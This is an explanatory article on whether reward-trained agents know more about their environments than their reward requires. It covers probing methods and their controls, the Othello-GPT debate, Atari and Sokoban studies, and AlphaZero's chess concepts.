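# What reward-trained agents know about their world: evidence from probing

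## What would it mean for an agent to know more than its reward required?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a single number, the reward. The system is called the agent, and what it acts on is called the environment, which could be a chessboard and an opponent, a simulated maze, or a room with a robot arm. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment then changes and returns a new observation and a reward, which may be zero for long stretches. Nobody shows the agent a correct action or points out which parts of an observation matter. For example, a chess program might get 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, and it has to learn anything it knows about bishops from those rewards.

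An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as π(a | h, g), the probability of taking action a given the task g and the history h of what the agent has observed and done. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards over an episode. The history matters because an observation usually shows only part of the environment's state. An agent that passed a key a minute ago, for example, must remember the key to make use of it now. Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates the reward still to come from a given situation. A Q-value estimates the reward still to come if the agent takes a particular action in that situation.

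In most current agents, neural networks compute both the policy and the value function. As a network processes an input, it produces many intermediate numbers, called activations. In a recurrent network, some of these, called the hidden state, carry over from one step to the next. If an agent has information about its present surroundings, the activations are the place to look for it.

Some agents, called model-based, have a separate component that learns to predict what the environment will do next. They can use it to predict the results of different actions before choosing one. A model-free agent has no such component. It maps history directly to action, and it isn't trained to predict anything except, if it has a value function, reward. It may still have information about how its environment behaves. In Zhu's view, a policy need not model the world explicitly, but good decisions often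 require it to capture parts of the environment implicitly. Here, a world model therefore means any information in the agent that is sufficient to predict what follows from an action in a situation, whether or not a separate component holds it.

### Two expectations

*Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, is optimistic about how much of this information reward should produce. It hypothesises that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward", as quoted in *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021). Its list of abilities begins with knowledge and learning and includes perception, language and generalisation. McGill University lecture slides based on the paper, also titled *Reward is Enough*, contrast this with the traditional approach in AI, which gives each ability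 its own goal, such as recognising objects for perception. Under the hypothesis, maximising reward is enough to produce all of these abilities if the environment is rich enough, because an agent that knows more about a demanding world can get more reward from it.

This claim differs from Sutton's older reward hypothesis, and Bowling, Martin and colleagues distinguish the two in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022). Sutton's hypothesis is that any goal or purpose can be described as maximising expected cumulative reward. The newer claim is about the abilities an agent gains by maximising reward. A person could accept that reward can describe any goal and still doubt that it teaches an agent much about the world. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that in some environments no reward of the standard kind can express certain tasks, and leaves for future work whether reward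 can induce the right "attributes of cognition, not just behavior".

Critics objected to the 2021 claim on several grounds. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called it so vague as to be almost meaningless. The complaint has some force when applied to knowledge, because a defender can explain any finding by saying that the agent learned the facts that served its reward and no others. Vamplew and colleagues reject much of the paper that made the claim, but they agree that a single reward number can be enough for an agent to acquire knowledge.

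Read strictly, though, the hypothesis is only that obtaining reward in a rich environment requires a great deal of knowledge. It does not predict that an agent will also learn facts that have no effect on its reward. Some researchers expect reward training to discard those facts and keep only what helps the agent obtain reward.

The formal root of that expectation is the idea of value equivalence, which *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced. A planning agent improves its value estimates through Bellman updates. To update the estimate for a situation, it takes the reward it expects at once and adds its current estimate for the situation it expects to land in:

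new v(s) = expected value of [r + v(s′)]

where s is the situation now, r the immediate reward and s′ the next situation (many versions also shrink the second term a little, to count later rewards for less). A model of the environment enters this formula only through its predictions of r and s′. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they yield the same updates. Suppose the walls of a maze change colour at random. A model that predicts the colours and a model that ignores them give identical updates as long as neither the reward nor the value estimates depend on colour, so for planning purposes the cheaper model is as good. It can even be better. According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), models trained on this principle can outperform conventional ones of the same capacity, because conventional training may spend some of that capacity on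 irrelevant aspects of the environment.

The principle is weaker than people sometimes assume. It implies that an agent can drop irrelevant facts without loss, but not that training will make it drop them. Which facts are irrelevant also depends on the set of policies and value functions that the model must support. Each addition to the set is another constraint, and fewer models satisfy them all, so an agent that has many different things to work out can ignore less about its world.

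### The Othello argument

The two expectations conflict in a comment thread about Othello-GPT, under an online post by the researcher Neel Nanda. Othello-GPT is a small network of the same type as GPT language models. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in transcripts of the board game Othello (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022), with no reward for winning.

Li and colleagues nevertheless found they could read the position of the discs from the network's activations. Nanda remarked in his post that a version trained on good play seemed to have a much worse model of the board than one trained on random legal play. A reader proposed teaching a network the legal moves first, freezing that part, and training extra layers on top of it to play well, so that the strong player would keep the good model of the board.

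One commenter expected that, in the limit of training, agents would not know more than their reward required. Because Othello has no hidden information and involves no chance, the commenter argued, all fully trained players converge on the same solution, become value equivalent and ignore any part of the board that doesn't affect the result. Knowledge of irrelevant board state is then "a wasteful bug", however it arose. The commenter imagined adding a "win" button to Othello, available on the first turn. The best possible agent would press it and never learn anything about Othello, however interesting the rest of the game might be. The commenter also gave a real example, chess endgame databases, which play perfectly even though nobody can find a concept of chess in them.

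Another commenter objected to both the forecast and its wording. Convergence results describe a limit that practical training does not reach, since developers stop earlier. Even a single optimal policy can run on many different networks, some of which use a model of the board while others use rules of thumb. One would need to know which of these networks training tends to produce. Saying that an agent "only wants to maximize reward" also confuses the learning process with the trained network. The commenter's earlier essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues this at length and reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting the reward. Earning a lot of reward in training does not make a network an optimizer in that sense. A later note limits the essay to model-free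 methods that adjust a policy directly, and in the thread the commenter agreed that a tree search, which explicitly compares the outcomes of possible moves, does optimize reward.

The two commenters ended closer together than they began. The first granted that outside simple problems most agents will never converge fully and will keep traces of a richer world model, while a small specialised network distilled from a large one would probably lose much more. Two networks that choose the same action in every situation earn the same reward, whatever else their activations carry, so reward alone does not select for the one that carries less. Surplus knowledge disappears only if it competes for something scarce, such as room in a small network, or if later updates overwrite it by accident. On this reasoning, there should be less of it in small networks, after long training and in narrow environments.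 The second commenter's point about language also applies here. If anything removes knowledge, it is the training, and a finished network does not work around anything.

The evidence that started the argument can't support either side, because both networks learned by predicting moves and neither earned a reward. Li and colleagues trained the "good" player on four-fifths of about 140,000 championship games between human experts, keeping the rest for validation, and trained the other version on 20 million random games. The championship network proposed illegal moves 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the other. They then used probes, which are small models trained afterwards to predict a fact from a network's activations. The best probe misread 9.4% of squares in the championship network and 1.7% in the other. Learning strategy may have made the championship network represent the board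 less accurately, but it also saw well over a hundred times fewer games, which might explain the whole gap. Finding out how reward affects knowledge requires probing agents that learned from reward.

### What "required" covers

Suppose an agent is in a room with a locked door. It earns 1 point when the door opens and loses 0.1 for every second it takes. There is a key somewhere in the room and a picture on the wall. The door is heavy in some episodes and light in others.

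Whether the door is open is a directly rewarded fact because it appears in the reward formula. The key's location is an indirectly relevant variable because it is not in the formula, but an agent needs it to predict reward or to choose well. An agent that cannot keep track of the key will wander and lose points.

The door's weight can matter for predicting reward even when it doesn't affect the best action. Suppose the best thing to do with any door is to push as hard as possible. The policy then doesn't need the weight, but the value function does because of the time penalty. An agent standing at the unlocked door can expect 0.9 points if the door is light and takes one second to open, but 0.5 if it is heavy and takes five. If there were also a crowbar in the corner that was worth fetching only for heavy doors, the policy would need the weight too. With neither a crowbar nor a time penalty,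 the weight would not affect the agent's actions or its reward.

The picture is an irrelevant variable because neither the reward nor the best action depends on it, now or later. This holds only if the choice of picture is unrelated to where the key is. If a seascape hangs wherever the key is under the mat, the picture becomes a clue, and a good agent will look at it.

A fact's class therefore depends on the reward formula, the range of situations in training and what else the agent can observe, and an experimenter has to check all three before calling a variable irrelevant. Training situations can also vary too little for a probe to be useful. If the key hangs on the same nail in every episode, the agent can reach it by a fixed route. It then behaves as though it knew where the key was, but its activations need not represent the location, and a probe has no differences to learn from. An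 agent can also know a relevant variable more precisely than the reward requires. To pick up the key, it must know the key's location to within a hand's breadth, so knowing it to the millimetre would exceed the requirement.

### What "knows" covers

In the weakest sense, an agent knows a fact if the fact is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the agent's activations. Even facts that play no part in the agent's behaviour can be decodable. In the Othello work, always guessing that a square was empty would be wrong 47% of the time, but a probe on an untrained network was wrong only about 25% of the time, because the input moves leave traces in the activations. The picture on the wall might be decodable for the same reason, since the camera image passes through the network.

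A stronger sense of knowing requires that the agent use the fact. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) describe probing as "correlational, not causal" and intervene to test for use. A researcher could alter an agent's activations so that they indicate a key on the shelf instead of under the mat, then see whether the agent walks to the shelf. When Nanda and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's activations so that a disc counted as the other player's, its predictions changed to fit the altered board. They averaged 0.10 errors relative to the legal moves on that board, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

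A network may also use what it represents only in part. From about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT sometimes computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this happened more often towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler shortcuts suffice once few squares are empty. Yet edits to the board representation still worked in endgames, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network was still using it.

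In the strongest sense, an agent knows more than its reward required if it can use what it knows for a new purpose. Suppose the door agent is now rewarded for putting the key on the windowsill. What it learned about the room might help, or it might have to start again from nothing. Vamplew and colleagues argue that an agent that has observed only its current reward "has no basis for adapting its behaviour" if that reward changes significantly. They propose giving the agent several reward signals at once, say one for the door and one for the windowsill. It can then learn what serves each of them, including any that currently have zero weight, and switch almost at once when the weights on the rewards change.

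The argument is sound about purposes, since the old reward could not have taught the door agent that windowsills would one day matter, but it is less convincing about information. The agent still has to find the key, and if its activations already represent where the key is, further training can build on that representation. Whether agents do benefit in this way has to be tested experimentally.

A claim that an agent knows more than its reward required should specify what kind of fact the agent knows and in what sense it knows it. Suppose an agent is rewarded for opening a door with a key, and its environment also contains a picture that is irrelevant to the task. If a probe can decode the picture from the agent's activations, the agent has surplus knowledge, but only of the weakest kind. If the picture changes the agent's behaviour, the agent has, if anything, learned a spurious association.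 The reward did require the agent to keep track of the key's location, but only for opening the door. If the agent can also use the location for other purposes, that ability is the surplus.

### Why language models are a poor test

Training an agent from scratch by trial and error can require too many resources to be practical, as Zhu notes, so developers often start with a language model that has already learned from internet-scale text and then train it with reward. That text describes many events, actions and their consequences. By learning to predict it, a model can learn which action suits a situation and also what follows from an action, which is the knowledge at issue here. A language model placed in the room with the locked door has already been trained on text about many keys and heavy doors before it receives any reward. If a probe then finds that the model represents the door's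 weight, we cannot tell whether it learned this from the reward or from the text.

Human demonstrations raise the same difficulty. Auxiliary losses, which are training objectives added to the reward, such as predicting the next observation, raise it more mildly, because an experimenter can turn one off, retrain the agent and compare the results. An experimenter can't do this with the text used to train a pretrained model, except by training a new agent without it.

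## How is knowledge read out of an agent, and what does a positive result show?

If a probe can predict a fact from an agent's activations in episodes the probe was not trained on, the activations contain information about that fact. It is harder to determine whether the agent learned that information and whether it uses it, and most of the work in a good study goes into these two questions.

### A probing study, step by step

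Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, probed a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid. They ran the trained agent for 3,000 episodes and recorded its activations at every step, along with labels, the true answers the probe has to predict. One label gave, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never". They could fill in this label only after the episode ended, because it depends on what the agent went on to do. Labels about the present, such as where a box is now, come directly from the simulator.

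Before training the probe, a researcher freezes the agent's weights. Otherwise, training would use the probe's errors to update the agent too, and the agent would learn the fact from the labels. Finding the fact there would then not show whether the agent had learned it from reward.

The Sokoban probes were linear. A linear probe gives each possible answer k a score

l_k = w_k · g

where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of weights that the probe learns. It predicts the answer with the highest score. The agent has 32 activations for each square in each layer, and there are five possible answers (four directions and "never"), so the smallest probe had only 160 weights.

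The last step is to test the probe on episodes that were not used to train it. Bush and colleagues used 1,000 episodes on a separate set of levels. Pooling all the frames and splitting them at random would be a mistake, because neighbouring frames of a game are almost identical. The test set would then contain near-copies of the training data, and the probe could score well by memorisation.

Accuracy can be misleading here, because the agent never pushes a box off most squares and a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore reported macro F1 instead. The F1 score for an answer is high only if the probe finds most of the cases where that answer is true and is usually right when it gives that answer. Macro F1 is the plain average of these scores, so rare answers count as much as common ones.

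### Labels from a game's memory

In many fields, labeling the data takes the most work in probing. To probe a network that processes street scenes, for instance, someone has to mark the cars. But a game's program stores the state of the game world in order to run, so a researcher can copy the labels from it.

In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) did this for 22 games on the Atari 2600, a console with 128 bytes of working memory. They used annotated copies of the games' code to find which byte stores which variable. The resulting benchmark, AtariARI, labels every frame with the values of that game's variables, such as the position of the ball in Breakout, the clock in Boxing or the room number in Montezuma's Revenge. There are 308 variables across all the games. The researchers dropped variables that hardly varied, then trained each linear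 probe on 35,000 frames and tested it on 10,000 others.

AtariARI is often relevant to reward-trained agents, but its main results compare encoders that were not trained on reward. An encoder is the part of a network that turns an image into activations. One encoder was untrained, with random weights. Four learned from the frames alone, for example by predicting the next frame or by telling consecutive frames from unrelated ones. The last learned directly from the labels. A reward-trained agent was used only to play the games and supply some of the frames.

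In an appendix, though, Anand and colleagues probed agents trained on reward with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Probes on the agents' activations had a mean F1 of 0.27, compared with 0.11 for always guessing the most common value and 0.38 for probes on an untrained network. The trained agents scored lower than the untrained network in 20 of the 22 games, tied in Asteroids and did better only in Tennis. These results seem to support the view that reward training discards information that isn't needed to earn reward, but Anand and colleagues call them preliminary, and some of the gap has little to do with earning reward. The gap was widest in Montezuma's Revenge, where the trained agents scored 0.07 and the untrained network 0.68, but PPO agents with the same amount of training averaged a reward of zero in that game.

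### What else could produce a good score?

Suppose a probe on the door-opening agent from the previous section predicts whether the key is under the mat, and is right 90% of the time. (The numbers in this example are invented.) If the key is under the mat in 80% of episodes, anyone who always answers "under the mat" scores 0.80 without looking at the agent. Recovery measures how far the probe gets beyond this baseline, as a share of the possible rise:

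recovery = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline) = (0.90 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.50

The researcher then trains a new probe on a network with the same architecture but random, untrained weights. This probe reaches 0.85, a recovery of 0.25. Since this network was never trained, half of the agent's apparent knowledge comes from the architecture, and only the other half could come from training.

An untrained network can score well on a probe because random weights scramble an image without erasing the information in it. In AtariARI's main comparison, the untrained encoder reached a mean F1 of 0.44, while an encoder trained to compress and reconstruct frames reached only 0.40. Without the untrained encoder for comparison, a reader might have attributed the trained encoder's score to its training, which had, if anything, lowered it.

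The choice of baseline affects how probe results are interpreted, as Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict moves in Othello, shows. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), probes on a randomly initialised version of the network fail. But by the error rates that Li and colleagues published, always guessing "empty" is right for about 47% of squares, the probe on the untrained network for about 75%, and the best probe on the trained one for 98.3%. The probe on the untrained network therefore covers slightly more than half the distance from guessing to perfect accuracy (a recovery of about 0.53), and the best probe on the trained network covers nearly all of it (about 0.97).

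A probe on the raw input tests whether the fact could already be read from the observation. Bush and colleagues ran such a probe on the Sokoban board. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) applied the same check to two learned simulators of Atari games, networks that predict frames but do not choose actions. It scored probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. In Pong, a probe on raw pixels scored −1.31 for the ball's position, whereas linear probes on the two simulators scored 0.97 and 0.98. So the simulators had transformed the pixels into a form from which a weighted sum can give the ball's position. An untrained network also transforms its input, so a study needs to probe one as well to test whether training was responsible.

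#### Did the probe do the work itself?

A probe with enough weights and training data can learn to compute a fact itself, as long as the activations preserve the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test to detect this. They probed ELMo, a language network, for the part of speech of each word. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech, so "dog" might be a preposition wherever it appeared. ELMo can't have learned these assignments, so a probe that predicts them correctly must have memorised them.

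A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, and it was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. The larger probe could memorise almost anything, so its high score on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely changed its accuracy on the real task. This gain in selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy is the main argument for small probes.

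Shuffling labels is a different test from a control task, though people often describe control tasks as "shuffled labels". *Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of small networks that process sequences, swapped labels between whole sequences, then trained a control probe on them. When the task was to track whether a count was odd or even, the control probe scored 50%, no better than guessing, while the real probes scored almost 100%. This shuffling can expose a leak between training and test data, or a label that is predictable from the time step alone. It can't measure memorisation in Hewitt and Liang's sense, because a shuffled label has no fixed link to its input that a probe could memorise and reuse in the test. An equivalent of their control for a maze-running agent would give each location a permanent random label.

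Critics of selectivity point out that a network's representation of which word it is reading helps a probe predict the random labels in a control task, even though nothing in the network is supposed to help. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probing method scored 74.48% on a control task and was the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite.

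Hewitt and Liang's results also complicate the subtraction in the key example, because two probes can reach similar scores by using different information. Linear probes scored 96.3% on a version of ELMo with untrained upper layers and 96.6% on ELMo's second trained layer, but their selectivities were 20.6 and 31.4. The probe on the untrained layers seems to have relied more on recognising individual words, and the probe on the trained layer more on grammar. The 0.3-point gap in scores would not show this difference, so subtracting an untrained network's recovery gives only a rough estimate of what training taught.

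#### Did the agent's own play make the fact easy to guess?

If the door agent always picks up the key within ten seconds, a probe can predict whether the agent has the key from the elapsed time alone. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, points out that a probe on an agent's own play can't distinguish a network that keeps track of its environment from an agent that keeps its environment in a few familiar states. The remedy is to probe the frozen network on recordings of random play.

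Random play, by contrast, rarely gets far, so it might never open the door, and its frames then can't be used to test what the agent knows about the room beyond. AtariARI includes frames from random players and from PPO agents that took a random action a fifth of the time to add variety.

### Why decodable does not mean used

If a probe passes all these checks, the agent's activations encode the fact, and training probably put it there in a form that is easy to read, though the agent may not use it.

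Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks keep information that doesn't help with their task. The networks classified pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In one experiment, the networks were trained only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help. Probes on these networks still distinguished past from present tense in new sentences with up to 83% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. Probes scored about the same on networks trained on an equal number of unrestricted pairs.

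Much of this information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that an earlier network had learned from text to represent each word. When the researchers started from random embeddings instead, one network's accuracy on tense fell from 83% to 63%, and recovery fell from 0.66 to 0.26. An agent built on a language model would inherit information in the same way. The remaining 0.26 may include information that just passed through from the input.

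Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which the network had no earlier knowledge to inherit. It received two strings of letters and had to decide whether they began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, where it did not affect the answer. Probes could still identify which strings contained a c, well above chance. When the researchers cut the network from 600 hidden units to 10, it did the task as well as before, but the probes detected the c less accurately. That fits the argument in the previous section that networks lose surplus knowledge when their capacity is limited. These networks were trained on correct answers rather than reward, but the result does not seem to depend on that difference.

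#### Changing the activations

Editing the activations to test for use, as in the previous section's example of the key on the shelf, is a causal intervention, and a linear probe supplies the recipe for it. Suppose w_mat and w_shelf are the probe's weights for "the key is under the mat" and "the key is on the shelf". The researcher replaces the activations g with

g′ = g + α(w_shelf − w_mat)

where α sets the size of the edit. This raises the probe's score for the shelf, relative to its score for the mat, by α times the squared length of (w_shelf − w_mat), so a large enough α makes the probe answer "shelf". That much is arithmetic. The experiment is to see whether the agent then walks to the shelf.

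A large enough edit in any direction will disturb a network, so edits need their own controls. Allchin compares the edit with a random one of the same length, and counts only cases where the agent switches to the action the new state calls for. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) also compares it with an edit towards a wrong target, and notes that an edit should leave unrelated information intact. If editing the key's location also erases the door agent's information about where the door is, the resulting change in behaviour is weak evidence about what the agent knows of the key.

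In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, larger shifts along the probe directions in one Atari simulator produced larger changes in its predictions, with a correlation of at least 0.96. KL divergence, the measure of change, captures how far the predictions moved but not whether the ball appeared in the right place. This correlation shows that the simulator is sensitive to a probe direction, but it is weaker evidence that the simulator uses that direction to represent the ball's position.

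Another approach is to delete the information and see what the network can no longer do. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes such an experiment by Elazar and colleagues, who found that a property's probe accuracy need not match its importance to the task. Deletion can also mislead, because a network may encode the same fact in several directions. *Refit the Probe* warns against concluding that a fact is unnecessary after removing only one direction. Researchers should train a new probe on the edited activations to check that the fact is gone.

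A probe can decode information that a network doesn't use, and can largely miss information that it does use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) copied activations from one image's run into another's in image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could decode the count from the activations at the objects' locations, but replacing those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped the answer, although probes could decode little of the count there.

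### Other instruments

Mutual information measures how much the activations A reduce uncertainty about a fact Z:

I(Z; A) = H(Z) − H(Z | A)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the fact, in bits, before reading the activations, and H(Z | A) is the uncertainty that remains after an ideal reader has read them. If the key is equally likely to be in any of four places, H(Z) is 2 bits. If half a bit of uncertainty remains after reading the activations, they carry 1.5 bits of information about where the key is. A real probe can do no better than the ideal reader, so its performance gives a lower limit on how much information the activations carry.

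The definition of mutual information doesn't depend on a choice of probe, but the measure can't distinguish an agent that has worked out where the ball is from a plain copy of the image. This is because processing can never add information, a rule that *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) uses to compare the stages of a network. In a game where everything is visible, the activations can't carry more information about the ball than the screen does, and an untrained network that preserved the screen perfectly would get the highest possible score. Mutual information is also hard to estimate, and Anand and colleagues note that the usual bounds can be loose when the true value is large.

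*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) evaluates a probe by how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule requires more bits, so the measure reflects both how easily and how accurately a fact can be extracted.

In *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) trained a decoder to answer English questions from an agent's internal state, without using the decoder's errors to train the agent.

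Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, object that probes for positions and scores must be made by hand for each game, and that nobody had shown that their results track how well an agent performs. They propose probing for the reward and an expert's action instead. Across nine Atari games, encoders that did better at predicting reward also led to better play. Reward prediction is therefore a good test for choosing an encoder, but both probes are poor tests for surplus knowledge, because reward training already teaches agents about reward and good actions.

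Behavioural tests observe what an agent does without examining its activations. For example, a researcher might move the key somewhere unusual and watch where the agent looks. Such tests are indispensable for finding out whether an agent can use its knowledge for a new purpose, but they seldom identify the cause of the behaviour. The type of agent in the Sokoban study plays better when it gets extra computation before it moves, which looks like planning. A set of complicated rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so Bush and colleagues examined the agent's activations. Failure is just as ambiguous, because an agent that walks past the key may not know where it is, or may know and be bad at steering. Allchin found cases where only a probe could distinguish such failures.

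### When a probe fails

Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative probing result can mean more than a positive one, because a network can't rely on information it doesn't have. But a probe can also miss information that is there. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* reports that, in one layer of an Atari simulator, a linear probe for the ball's position had an R² of −0.27, while a nonlinear probe had an R² of 0.91. Results also depend on the labels. Linear probes did poorly on Othello-GPT when the discs were labelled "black" and "white", but did well once Nanda and colleagues labelled them by whether they belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

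When a probe fails to find a fact in an agent, a supervised capacity check narrows down the possible reasons. The researcher trains a fresh network of the agent's shape directly on the labels. If this network can't learn them, the architecture may be unable to hold the fact, or the observations may not reveal it, so the agent's failure isn't evidence about reward. If it can, the fact was learnable, and reward training didn't produce it in a form the probe could read. In AtariARI, the encoder trained on labels serves as this check. It scored only 0.52 in Asteroids, so another encoder's 0.49 there was close to the best available, though far from a perfect score of 1.

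The check has to be thorough, because supervised training can also fail to learn everything a network can represent. In Tennis, the supervised encoder scored 0.61 on frames from PPO play, while a probe of a PPO agent's own activations scored 0.66. Allchin reports a network that seemed unable to represent its environment's state after training on 10,000 labelled samples but represented it perfectly after 104,000.

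Even a successful capacity check doesn't prove that the agent lacks the fact. On frames from PPO play in Pong, the supervised encoder scored 0.87 and the PPO agent 0.09, slightly below an untrained network. Yet PPO agents with this training won Pong by the full 21 points, which they could hardly do without responding to the ball. The probe had to predict the exact value of a byte, out of 256, from a weighted sum of the network's activations. The agent may need only a rough position, or may encode the position in a way that a weighted sum can't recover. Researchers can repeat a failed test with a nonlinear probe, as Allchin did for 106 small environments where linear probes had recovered less than half of what they could. In 103 of them, the nonlinear probe also fell short.

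## What do self-play systems know about chess, Hex and Go?

Board games are a convenient place to look for knowledge that came from reward. People have studied some of them for centuries and have names for the concepts that matter, such as king safety in chess. Some of the strongest players are programs that learned without any human games, so whatever they know about these concepts must have come from the rules and from winning and losing.

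### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), consists of a neural network and a search. Given a position, the network outputs an estimate v of the game's result and a list p with a probability for each move. The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, uses the rules of the game to play out possible continuations. It favours moves with a high p, gets v for the positions they lead to, and spends more of its simulations on moves that turn out well. AlphaZero then plays a move that did well in the search, a copy of it replies in the same way, and so on to the end of the game. Training adjusts the network to reduce

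(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a penalty on large weights. Here z is the result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and π holds the probability that the search gave each move. The first term pulls the network's estimate towards what happened in the game, and the second pulls its first guess at a move towards the choice the search made after looking ahead. The search usually chooses better than the network's first guess, so the network improves, and a better network improves the next search. In the run that McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied, this cycle began with random weights and went on for a million training steps, with 800 simulations before each move.

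The results of games are the only outside information AlphaZero gets about which positions are good. It is given the rules, because its search needs them to play out continuations. (A successor, MuZero, has to learn the effects of moves.) But the network has to learn which moves are legal. It assigns a probability to each of 4,672 conceivable moves, and early in training, from games of random play, it starts to put most of the probability on the legal ones.

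### Human concepts in a chess network

McGrath and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained in this way represents the concepts that human players use. Some of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. Its hand-written evaluation function scores material (the pieces each side has left), mobility, king safety, threats, space and other features separately, then combines the scores into a total. The researchers wrote another 116 concepts themselves, which were more specific, such as whether a piece is pinned or whether a side still has both its bishops.

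The researchers took positions from 100,000 human games, computed the value of each concept for every position, and ran the positions through the network. They then trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions and tested them on others. Each of the network's 20 layers has 16,384 activations, enough for a probe to fit chance patterns in the data, so they penalised the probe's weights to make it rely on a small fraction of the activations. They repeated this for every layer and for copies of the network saved at many points in training. The results showed when in training a probe could first read each concept, and in which layers.

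For concepts with a range of values, the score was R². For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time, and the score was in effect recovery. The maps include the raw input (layer 0) and the untrained network (step 0) as controls. The journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), reports that a third control, a probe for random labels, scored zero everywhere. Every copy of the network processed the same human games, so a copy's own style of play could not make a concept easier to guess.

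Stockfish's total score was hard to predict because it sums up a whole position. Early in training, probes could hardly predict it from the network, but from 64,000 steps onwards they reached an R² above 0.75 after ten layers. Probes also learned to detect whether the player to move was in check, could capture the enemy queen, or faced checkmate on the opponent's next move. The checkmate threat is the most informative of these because it depends on moves the opponent has not yet made. Probes detected it more accurately in each successive layer, and McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network looks at least one move ahead by itself. Researchers have since looked for longer look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same kind.

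Some results depended heavily on the penalty on the probe's weights. The difference between the two sides' piece counts is simple arithmetic, but probes could read it only after the network had been trained. The input spreads that difference over hundreds of numbers, more than a penalised probe can use, whereas the trained network seems to gather it into a few activations. The penalty may also explain some failures. Probes did badly on the number of pawns on the same colour squares as a bishop, and a few concepts scored close to zero in every layer at every stage. A disproportionate number of the failures involved pawns. Pawns usually outnumber every other type of piece, so a fact about them may be spread over more activations than the probe could use.

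In well-trained networks, probes for three other concepts, threats, material and imbalance (a score for the mix of pieces), did best in an early layer and much worse in later ones. The network may use these facts to compute something else and then drop them, or it may re-encode them in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. If it drops them, probing only the last layer would miss knowledge that the network used in earlier layers.

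#### When the concepts appeared

Probes began to detect many concepts at around 32,000 steps, about 3% of the way through training. To test whether the network used these concepts in its evaluation, v, McGrath and colleagues approximated v with a weighted sum of concept scores and tracked the weights over training. The weight on material began to grow at 16,000 steps. The weights on king safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000, about when the probes began to succeed. Space gained a small weight later, and imbalance had almost none. With piece counts alone, the weights settled close to the piece values taught to beginners.

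Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, compared successive copies of AlphaZero using a random sample of 100 games for each pairing, and gave his opinion before he saw the measurements. In his view, the copy from 32,000 training steps beat the one from 16,000 because it understood better what the pieces were worth, and the copy from 64,000 beat the one from 32,000 mainly because it judged attacks on the king better. This order matches the fitted weights, although any chess teacher might have predicted it. Kramnik also thought that tactical skill came before positional skill. This had weaker support, because the 64,000-step copy's advantage over the 32,000-step copy was almost the same in tactical openings (an estimated 365 rating points) as in quiet ones (343).

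#### Did winning require them?

AlphaZero was given no information about the value of queens or the danger of an exposed king, and its reward formula includes neither, but it could hardly have predicted results without learning about both. Material, king safety and threats of checkmate are therefore indirectly relevant variables. Stockfish's total score is more closely related to the reward because it estimates who is winning, which AlphaZero's network was also trained to do. A high R² for that score mainly means that two strong programs evaluate most positions similarly.

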